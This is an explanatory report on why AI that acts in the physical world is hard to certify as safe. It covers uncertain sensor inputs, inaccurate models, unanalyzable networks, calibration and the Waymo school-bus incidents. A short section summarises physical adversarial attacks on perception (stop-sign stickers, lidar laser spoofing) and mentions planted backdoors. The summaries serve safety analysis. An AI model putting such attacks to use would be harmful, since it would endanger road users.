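# Why embodied AI is hard to certify as safe: uncertain inputs, inaccurate models and neural networks that resist analysis

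## Embodied AI, its control loop, and what certification requires

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses, decides and acts through a physical device such as a car, a drone or a robot. In a driverless car, cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) feed data to a computer, which steers and brakes. Another example is a robot that carries shelves through a warehouse, around people and fallen boxes. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a panel discussion by engineers from the car and robot industries, distinguishes such machines from older automation, which mostly runs predefined sequences in structured places. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for agents whose learned abilities work in a loop with their surroundings, which excludes a welding arm that repeats one programmed path.

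The car and the warehouse robot are also cyber-physical systems, in which software and a physical process continuously affect each other. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems* that the computational and physical parts together determine how the whole system behaves. The category also includes systems without AI, such as antilock brakes. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, describes embodied systems as cyber-physical systems that have become increasingly autonomous and self-learning.

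Certifying such a machine means showing, before people share a road or an aisle with it, that it will be safe enough. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations agency announced the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the regulation requires manufacturers to present structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The standard is driving at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

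That evidence is hard to produce because these machines rely on neural networks. A neural network is a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by fitting the function to examples, so no engineer writes down what the network should do with a particular camera image. Using neural networks creates or worsens three separate difficulties: sensor readings leave the true situation in doubt, the models inside the machine are partly wrong, and the networks are hard to analyze. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The machine's control loop shows where each one arises.

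### The loop in four lines

- y = h(x, ξ): the sensors turn the situation into a reading.
- x̂ = p(y): the perception network turns the reading into an estimate of the situation.
- u = π(x̂): the policy turns the estimate into an action.
- x′ = f(x, u) + w: physics turns the action into a new situation.

The state x holds the physical facts that matter for control. For a car approaching an obstacle, x can be just the distance d and the speed v. For the warehouse robot, x holds the robot's position, heading and speed and the positions of people nearby. The reading y is what the sensors deliver, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The function h represents the sensor together with the scene in front of it, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) represents everything that changes the reading but isn't part of the state, such as lighting, weather, dirt on the lens or the colour of the obstacle.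 Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use the same split and point out that a camera has no closed-form description, which means nobody can write h as a formula.

The perception network p produces x̂, an estimate of the state x. The policy π, often a second neural network, chooses the action u, such as a braking command. The function f describes the vehicle's physics, and w represents the disturbances that f leaves out, such as wind, slope and uneven grip. The new state x′ then replaces x and the loop runs again, typically many times a second.

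(Letters vary from author to author. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, have the same loop but write p for the sensor and q for the estimator. Some newer systems merge p and π into one large network, which removes x̂ as a quantity that anyone can inspect.)

Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the sensors read next. According to Feng and colleagues, embodied AI differs in practice from other AI because physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it, so a perception model that is harmless in a desktop program can be hazardous once it drives actuators.

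### A car that has to stop

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. Its reaction time is 0.5 s, which covers the wait for the next camera frame, the computation and the build-up of brake pressure. The car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m in that time, then brakes at 6 m/s². A vehicle that slows at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 400/12 = 33.3 m. The car therefore needs 43.3 m in total. At other speeds, with v in m/s, it needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres.

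Suppose the policy is to brake fully as soon as the estimated distance falls to 43.3 m. With perfect estimates, the car stops just short of the obstacle, with no margin. Now suppose the camera delivers 20 frames a second and the perception network misses the obstacle in five consecutive frames, starting when the car reaches that distance. The same errors in a program that sorts photographs would produce only five wrong labels, but in the car they delay braking by a quarter of a second. The car covers another 5 m in that time and hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h).

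Researchers use a similar benchmark. In the emergency-braking case that Akinwande and colleagues study, the state is again distance and speed. A network estimates the distance from a simulated 32 × 32 pixel camera image, and a learned controller issues a braking command 20 times a second.

### Where the three problems sit

Input uncertainty enters in the first line of the loop, where the machine receives y but does not know ξ, and so cannot invert h to recover x. On an unlit road, a box 40 m ahead and a box 1.5 times as wide and tall 60 m ahead can fill the same pixels, so that h(x₁, ξ₁) = h(x₂, ξ₂) although x₁ and x₂ differ. The car could stop 16.7 m short of the box at 60 m, but it is already too close to stop for the one at 40 m. No amount of training would let a network tell the two apart from that reading, because the reading does not contain the information needed. *Safe AI* (Rueß and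 Burton, 2022) gives other examples of input uncertainty, such as lens flare in video and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. Sometimes the machine can act to get a better reading. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) gives the example of an unidentifiable object 100 m ahead, where the vehicle should slow down and move closer until its vision system may recognise it.

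Model inaccuracy is the difference between what a model predicts and what is or will be true. It enters the loop in two places. The first is the perception network p, a learned model, which is inaccurate when a reading contains enough information for the right answer and the network still gets it wrong. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to rely on snow in the background, even though the images were clear enough to tell the animals apart.

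The model of the physics can also be wrong. Designers never know f exactly, so they use an approximate model of it to choose the policy and build simulators. In the stopping-car example, they assumed braking of 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the tyres manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop. A car that starts to react 43.3 m from the obstacle will then hit it at about 11.5 m/s, even with flawless perception. Designers can include the difference in the disturbance w and plan for every w up to some limit, but this ensures safety only if the real disturbance stays within that limit.

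Analyzability is the degree to which one can establish what a component will do on all inputs without trying each one. This is easy for a short formula. Since 0.5v + v²/12 grows with v, its largest value between 0 and 20 m/s is at 20 m/s, so there is no need to try the speeds in between. Trying every input to a perception network is impossible even for the tiny benchmark image, because 1,024 pixels with 256 shades of grey make about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible images. The alternative is to reason from the network's weights, but there is seldom a way to do that for large networks. So nobody can put a limit on the error of p, or on the output of a learned policy π, over all the inputs that might arrive.

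The lack of a limit on the perception network's error matters because such a limit would make much of the rest of the problem tractable. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) treats the network as a sensor that returns part of the state plus an error, so that the established theory of control with noisy sensors applies. Lin and colleagues similarly write the estimated state as x̂ = x + e, and remark that one can always choose a bound on e large enough to cover every error the system will meet, but that this makes the system excessively cautious. In the stopping-car example, if the network never overstates the distance by more than E metres, braking at an estimated 43.3 + E metres is enough. If E is 5 m, the car brakes only slightly early. If the smallest E that anyone can defend is 100 m, the car has to brake for everything that seems to be within 143.3 m, which in a city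 means all the time. No finite E covers an obstacle that the network misses altogether, because missing it amounts to overstating its distance without limit.

A perception mistake can come from input uncertainty or model inaccuracy, and often comes from both. Fog, for example, removes information from the image, and a network trained on few foggy images makes poor use of what remains. Rueß and Burton note the irony that engineers often turn to machine learning because inputs are messy, and the learned function then adds uncertainties of its own. Lack of analyzability causes no crash by itself, but it limits what anyone can show about the system. A network might be right about every image it will ever receive and still be impossible to certify. An analysis might also succeed by proving that a network is bad.

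### How engineers certify conventional software

Suppose the car had an older emergency brake that measures distance by radar and applies the stopping formula. Certification starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong (the car brakes too late, or brakes hard for no reason with a lorry behind it) and rate how likely and severe each outcome is. They then turn the hazards into requirements. roboticlab.eu's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, a teaching text, works through this for a braking system under the car industry's functional safety standard. Engineers turn the goal of sufficient braking under all conditions into a safety concept with redundancy, such as two independent brake circuits, and then turn that concept into technical requirements for sensors and software. The most detailed requirements are ones a programmer can implement, such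 as commanding full braking if the measured distance is at most 0.5v + v²/12.

Traceability means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and linking each line of code back to a requirement so that every line has a purpose. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. In its strictest common form, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A branch that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or dead code. For the most critical parts, engineers can add a proof. With a rule this short, a person or a program can prove that it gives the command whenever it should, at every speed and distance.

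Hazard analysis stays almost the same when a camera and a perception network replace the radar, because it concerns the car and not the code. The other steps depend on a written description of the behaviour. In a traditional design every component has a written functional specification, whereas for a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the specification is a set of training examples. Traceability fails because no particular weight implements "stationary obstacle". Structural coverage becomes trivially easy to achieve and provides almost no information about how the network behaves. The code that runs a network consists largely of loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function to the result, so a handful of images may execute every line without showing what the network will do with the next image.

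A safety proof needs a precise statement of what the perception component must do. Rueß and Burton sketch how to derive one from the safety of the whole system. Let S be the set of safe states, which for the car are those from which it can still stop. Emergency braking is safe if it never takes the car out of S. Working backwards through the controller gives, for each state in S, the estimates on which the controller will act safely, and perception must return one of them. For the stopping car, a simple sufficient requirement is that the estimated distance exceeds the true one by at most E. This is hard to check because the network receives pixels rather than distances. The check must cover every ξ as well as every state in S, and there is no formula for how the camera produces the image. The National Academies raise the same difficulty when they ask how one would specify that there is a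 car in an image.

Rueß and Burton also list broader assumptions behind traditional safety engineering: a human operator who can take over, deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context, and a complete and correct specification before operation begins. The first assumption fails for emergency braking, which has to act faster than a person can. Their point about determinism needs a qualification, because a perception network whose weights stay fixed after training will usually give the same answer to the same image. But testers can no longer infer from its answer to one image how it will answer a similar one.

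The engineers whose views Li and colleagues report want to keep the older methods of hazard analysis, traceability and failure analysis, and extend them to cover dependence on data, probabilistic behaviour and performance that drifts over time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely, which is a reason to keep analysing the whole machine.

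### Operational design domain and safety case

A system only has to be safe within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and tasks, in which it is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a car that drives itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. In the control loop, the ODD narrows the range of x, ξ and w that a safety claim has to cover. The stopping car's ODD would be dry asphalt and speeds of at most 20 m/s, because the 43.3 m figure holds only under those conditions. A warehouse robot has a far narrower ODD, with a flat floor and steady light.

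The National Academies give two reasons why an operational design domain (ODD) helps less than one might hope. First, the machine has to detect when it leaves the domain, and if it uses a learned vision component to check for fog, that check will sometimes be wrong too. Second, new things keep appearing on open roads even within the domain. For example, a new type of vehicle can turn up on a dry freeway at noon.

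A safety case ties the evidence together. Rueß and Burton define it, following a British defence standard, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application and operating environment. A bare-bones safety case for the stopping car would rest on five claims:

1. The car drives only inside its ODD.
2. On dry asphalt the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s².
3. Waiting for a frame, computing and building up brake pressure take at most 0.5 s together.
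4. The policy commands full braking whenever the estimated distance is 43.3 + E metres or less.
5. The perception network never overstates the distance to a stationary obstacle by more than E.

If all five claims hold, the car stops in time. Brake tests can support claim 2, and timing measurements can support claim 3. Claim 4 concerns a short piece of code that someone can prove correct. Claim 1 depends on the ODD check. All three problems make claim 5 hard to support. Since formal methods do not scale to large networks, the National Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing instead.

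Claim 5 does not have to say "never", however. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a proof that a system is safe in every scenario from a proof that its failure rate stays below a threshold, and argues for the latter. Its example thresholds are 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. With a threshold, a few bad distance estimates no longer invalidate the safety case, but somebody has to show how rare they are under conditions that match the road.

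## Uncertain inputs: noise, occlusion, unfamiliar scenes and attacks

Input uncertainty would cause some bad distance estimates even with a perfect perception network. In the notation of the control loop, the states that fit a reading y form the set

X(y) = {x : h(x, ξ) = y for some ξ in Ξ}

where Ξ is the range of outside conditions ξ that the machine might meet. If X(y) contains a single state, there is no input uncertainty. If it contains several, a designer can have the policy act on the most dangerous one. The stopping car would then brake fully whenever any state in X(y) puts an obstacle within 43.3 m.

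This worst-case rule is practical only when the set of possible states is small. When the road beside a parked van looks clear, a child could always be about to run out, and a car that assumed this would crawl past every parked van. Designers therefore also need P(x | y), the probability of each state x given the reading y, which depends on the cause of the uncertainty.

### Noise, delay, blocked views and bad weather

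Sensor noise makes readings vary even when the scene stays the same. Pixel values flicker, and a lidar's measured distance to a fixed wall changes slightly from pulse to pulse. If the errors are independent, averaging n readings reduces the error by a factor of about √n. Averaging does not remove a constant error, such as when a camera has slipped in its mount and every obstacle seems farther away than it is.

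Suppose the stopping car's distance reading may be up to 10% too high, for whatever reason. The car needs 43.3 m to stop, and at that true distance the reading could be 47.7 m, so the car must start braking when the reading falls to 47.7 m. If it waits until the reading falls to 43.3 m, the true distance may be only 39.4 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). The drawback of braking earlier is only that the car stops 4.3 m short of the obstacle when the reading is exact.

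Delay makes an accurate reading out of date. The car's half-second reaction time already includes the normal delay, but if an overloaded computer adds another 0.1 s, the obstacle is 2 m closer than the reading shows. With the 10% error as well, the car must start braking when the reading is 49.9 m. The car can use its own speed to correct for its movement during the delay, but it can't correct for what a pedestrian has done in that time.

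Occlusion means something blocks the line of sight. In an ambiguous scene, the object is unobstructed, but the reading still fits several states, as with the two boxes of different sizes on the unlit road.

Fog, glare and darkness leave an object in view but remove information about it. Fog scatters light, which lowers the contrast of a camera image and sends some lidar pulses back before they reach anything solid. Low sun can saturate part of an image, so that every pixel there has the maximum value regardless of what is in the scene. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates these external causes from internal ones, such as a failing sensor, and notes that the two can combine when heat or humidity wears out the hardware.

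### Unfamiliar scenes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. It can make a measured error rate wrong even when the network hasn't changed. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 1 of 1,000 clear images and in 1 of 20 foggy ones. On a test set with 1% foggy images, it misses about 0.15% of obstacles. In a city where 20% of the images are foggy, it misses about 1.1%, roughly seven times the rate measured in the test.

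It is harder to plan for a scene that was absent from training than for a change in the proportions of familiar scenes. In December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and driverless taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, froze and blocked other cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). A dark traffic light isn't necessarily hard to see, and a human driver who has never met a whole district of them can still work out that drivers now have to negotiate the junction. Freezing was a cautious response for each car, but many cars freezing at once obstructed traffic.

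An unfamiliar scene does not always involve input uncertainty in the strict sense. The sensor reading may fit only one state, but one the network has never learned to identify. Engineers often treat unfamiliar scenes and uncertain inputs together because both can lead to the same wrong estimate, but the remedies differ.

### Deliberate manipulation

Testers can estimate how often ordinary bad conditions occur, but an attacker looks for the condition ξ that does the most harm, however rare it is in nature. A low error rate on ordinary images is therefore no evidence of safety against attacks.

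*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, distinguishes adversarial attacks, which make small changes to the input, from sensor attacks, which feed a sensor false signals or jam it. It also covers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model before it is used. Of the 29 adversarial attacks on vision that the survey lists, 14 work through physical objects or light in the scene, so the attacker needs no access to the target's computer.

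The best-known example is an altered stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real sign and filmed it from a moving car. A research network that classified each frame separately, and whose workings they knew in full, labeled it a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than the earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so fooling most of the frames isn't enough to hide it.

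An attacker can use laser light to make a lidar lose its returns from a real obstacle, as Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) showed in *You Can't See Me*. In their moving-vehicle tests, the attack removed 90% of the obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

These attacks exploit different weaknesses. A person can still read the stop sign under its stickers, so the network's mistake comes from an inaccurate model. The lidar attack removes the obstacle from the sensor reading, so no network could detect it from that lidar alone. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can produce the same perceptual failure, so a defence against one may also help with the other.

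### What more training data can and cannot remove

Statisticians call doubt aleatoric (from the Latin for dice) if more training data would not remove it, and epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge) if more data would. Let d be the distance to an obstacle, and let θ stand for the weights of a network. Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data, and they may disagree about a new image. The total variance of d then splits into two parts:

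Var(d | y) = E[Var(d | y, θ)] + Var(E[d | y, θ])

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the uncertainty in each network's own prediction, averaged over the networks. The second, the epistemic part, is how much the networks' best estimates differ.

Take the box that could be at 40 m or 60 m, and two equally plausible networks. Network A gives each distance a probability of one half, so its mean is 50 m and its variance 100 m². Network B gives 60 m a probability of 0.7, so its mean is 54 m and its variance 84 m². The aleatoric part is the average of 100 and 84, or 92 m². The epistemic part is the variance of the two means, 4 m². With many more images of such boxes the networks would come to agree, and the 4 would shrink to zero. But if near and far boxes really are equally common, the aleatoric part would rise to 100. The total doubt would go up slightly, from 96 to 100, because network B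 had been too sure of itself. (Whether a real network's stated probabilities deserve trust is a matter of calibration, which takes separate tests.)

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van. If no pixel in the image depends on the child, a network cannot learn to tell whether the child is there, however many images it trains on, so the doubt is aleatoric. Doubt about how often people step out from behind vans is epistemic, because more data can reduce it, for example by showing that they do so more often outside a school at drop-off time. If the child's feet or shadow are visible, a network that has not learned to use them has epistemic doubt that its designers could easily mistake for aleatoric doubt. A network that receives the last five seconds of video instead of one frame may see the child walk behind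 the van, which leaves little doubt of either kind.

Whether uncertainty is "aleatoric" depends on the sensors and the moment. A second camera or a few metres of forward movement can sometimes remove uncertainty that training can't. Until then the policy has to allow for it, which for a hidden pedestrian mostly means slowing down. By the stopping car's formula, the car can stop for a child who appears 5 m ahead only if it is travelling at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) or less.

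NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of stopped vehicles near a school. A 9-year-old got out of one of them and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The SUV was on the side the Waymo car was coming from, so it probably blocked the view. The car braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s) the car would need 8.6 m to stop, so even with better perception it could not have stopped in time for a child who came into view any closer than that. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, which is a question about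 its driving policy.

### Combining sensors

Cars carry several kinds of sensor because each leaves different things uncertain. A camera captures colour and fine detail but measures distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance precisely but loses range in fog. Radar works in fog and measures speed directly, but at coarse resolution. Sensor fusion combines their readings into one estimate, ideally keeping only the states that fit every reading. The box at 40 m and the larger box at 60 m look the same in a camera image, but a lidar return from 40 m rules out the larger one.

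Fusion also reduces noise, by an amount that depends on how correlated the sensors' errors are. If two sensors each have an error with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has standard deviation σ√((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. This is a reduction of 29% when ρ = 0, but less than 3% when ρ = 0.9.

Correlated sensor failures can make missed obstacles much more likely than a safety case assumes. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million, and a safety case might rest on that figure. Now suppose all the misses occur in thick fog, which is present 1% of the time and in which each sensor misses 1 obstacle in 10. Each sensor still misses 1 in 1,000 overall. But even if their misses are independent of each other within the fog, both miss the same obstacle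 1 time in 100 there, or 1 in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times the original figure.

Other shared causes of failure include spray from a lorry that coats every sensor on the front of the car, and a clock error that pairs a new camera image with an old lidar scan. A van can hide a child from the camera and the lidar, while the radar picks up only an occasional echo from under the van. Networks for different sensors can also have the same gap in their training data.

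Designers must also decide what a car should do when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, it will miss few obstacles but will also brake hard for manhole covers. If it brakes only when two sensors agree, an attacker can hide an obstacle by blinding one of them. The survey by Li and colleagues lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the challenges that research has overlooked.

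### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car approached the right side of a school bus from a side street in Atlanta while the bus was letting students off. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the left side, is out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and past the extended stop arm. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which the car approached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo over school bus safety*.

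That claim of occlusion is plausible for the moment when the car stopped, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus and the main warning lights face forward and backward. But a stopped school bus with students getting off very probably has its signals on, whether or not a camera can see them. The front lights should also have come into view as the car rounded the bus. Hidden lights are therefore a poor explanation of why the car went ahead, even if they can explain why it lacked information.

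They fit the incidents in Austin, Texas, even less well. The school district's buses have cameras that film passing vehicles. In a letter of 20 November 2025 that NHTSA (2025) published, the district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one video, described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was off the road. The car may have stopped only for the student, so the stop doesn't prove that it had detected the bus's signals. But a car coming along the same street as the bus faces the lights, so the viewing angle in Atlanta doesn't explain these incidents.

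Waymo gave a different cause when it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only after a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. This makes it a case of model inaccuracy, in which a wrong prediction overrode a correct decision to stop. The report dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, but doesn't name a city. If the two are the same event, Waymo has given two different explanations for it.

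The recall's explanation accounts well for cars that stopped and then drove on, but not for all the recorded incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the Austin district alone had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. Koopman has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years and is a severe critic of the company, but the Austin district's transport director also says, in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that the cars treat a bus like a stop sign and that some don't stop at all.

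A driver should stop at a stop sign on a post and then go, but a stop sign on a school bus means something quite different, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman expects rare situations with their own rules to be hard for systems that learn driving from examples, but offers this as a topic for discussion, not a finding about Waymo. There is some circumstantial evidence for it. In December, Waymo met the Austin school district to review data collection on bus light patterns in various conditions, which it would have had little reason to do if its cars had always recognised the lights. More examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they would not help when the lights are out of sight.

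Waymo installed its fix gradually between 5 and 17 November 2025. Five of the 19 Austin violations came after a letter of 5 November in which the company reassured the district about the updates, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. Later incidents can't have involved the old software. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus that morning.

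Here the software detected its own uncertainty and referred the question to a worker, which was a sensible design. But the worker's answer was in effect another sensor reading, and it was wrong. Three cars had just driven between the Waymo car and the bus and could have briefly blocked the view, although the signals stayed on throughout. The system would not have needed the answer if it had waited until the bus moved off.

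Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after the fix was supposed to be complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

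Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on a record of the violation. Austin's buses have cameras, but Koopman observes that reports in Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching.

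## Measuring how unsure a perception network is

A car can slow down in doubtful cases, or call a remote worker as the Waymo car in Austin did, only if its software estimates its uncertainty as a number. Most networks that classify images already output a confidence score with each label, such as 0.95 for "pedestrian", but the way they compute this score gives no reason to read it as a 95% chance that the label is right.

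### Confidence scores and calibration

For each possible label, the last layer of the network computes a number called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of label i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

If "obstacle" has a logit of 4 and "clear road" a logit of 1, the score for "obstacle" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95. Training raises the score of the correct label on the training images. Once the network labels nearly all of them correctly, training can still raise the scores by making the logits larger. Larger logits also push the highest score toward 1 on new images, including ones the network gets wrong. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks are often overconfident.

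A network is calibrated if 90% of the detections it scores at 0.9 are right, 60% of those it scores at 0.6, and so on. The usual measure of how far a network falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the detections into bins by score, take the gap between the mean score and the fraction correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the detections. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

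| Score | Detections | Mean score | Fraction correct | Gap | Gap × share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the scores are off by 8 percentage points on average. In the top bin, 12% of the detections are wrong, three times the rate expected from the scores.

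*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) adapts this measure to networks that locate objects around a car. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to that of a real object, and a stricter version gives partial credit that falls to zero at an error of 2 m. Both versions count only detections, so a missed pedestrian falls into no bin. A network could miss half of all pedestrians and still have an ECE of zero. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that the stopping car is safe, because its worst failure is a missed obstacle.

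The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the score for "obstacle" drops from 0.95 to 0.82. The highest-scoring label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose the T that fits best on held-out images.

But the same T applies to every image, whatever the weather. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on networks for satellite images. With T fitted on clean images, the ECE of one network under cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. The clean images contained no information about how cloud would affect the scores.

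Beemelmanns and colleagues vary T from one detection to the next. Their detector represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers, and a second model learns which lists are typical of correctly detected objects in the training data. The less typical the list, the more the method corrects the score. The method calibrated both a camera-based and a lidar-based detector better than the standard corrections did, in normal conditions and under distribution shift. It can only help when the shift changes those 256 numbers.

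### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same job. Engineers might train five networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and run all five on every new image. The mean of their outputs is the estimate, and the standard deviation measures how much they disagree. Suppose that on a clear day the five networks put an obstacle at 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45 m. The mean is 43 m and the standard deviation is 1.4 m. In fog they might give 38, 45, 51, 61 and 70 m, with a mean of 53 m and a standard deviation of 11 m. The stopping car should not rely on that mean, and a cautious policy would use the shortest estimate, 38 m.

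The spread reflects only epistemic uncertainty, so it can be small even when the answer is badly wrong. For the box that could be at 40 m or 60 m, five well-trained networks that each output only a best guess may all give 50 m. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same errors in situations the data doesn't cover.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including reading chest X-rays and identifying wild animals. They tested the networks under real shifts, such as images from a different scanner or region. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both normal and shifted data, whichever calibration method was used with them. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked best under shift, but on several tasks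 it gave worse calibration on normal data than scaling the average.

*Beyond Accuracy* is less encouraging, because its ensembles helped only partly under cloud and left large calibration errors. Neither study used driving data, so they support the view that ensembles usually help but don't show how much one would help a car in fog. An ensemble of five networks also needs five times the computation of one, in a loop that may run 20 times a second. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses a single network, but it still has to run that network several times per image, with random parts switched off each time.

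### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. Engineers build one in three steps:

1. They choose a score for unusualness. The simplest is 1 minus the network's highest softmax score. Another is the distance between the image's features (the numbers in one of the network's inner layers) and the features of the nearest training images.
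2. They compute the score for held-out familiar images and set a threshold that, for example, 95% of them stay below.
3. In use, the detector raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold, and the machine can then switch to a fallback.

A threshold like this gives a false alarm on 5% of familiar images, which at 20 frames a second is one every second on average. The 5% figure doesn't measure how many unfamiliar images the detector misses.

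Researchers use AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including weather, blur and noise, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that rely on stored statistics of the training images fell to an AUROC of about 0.5.

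Bad weather changes the features of everything in a scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a vision model is trained on daytime images and then used at night. If its detector measures distance from the daytime images, an ordinary car at night may look as unusual as a type of vehicle absent from the training data.

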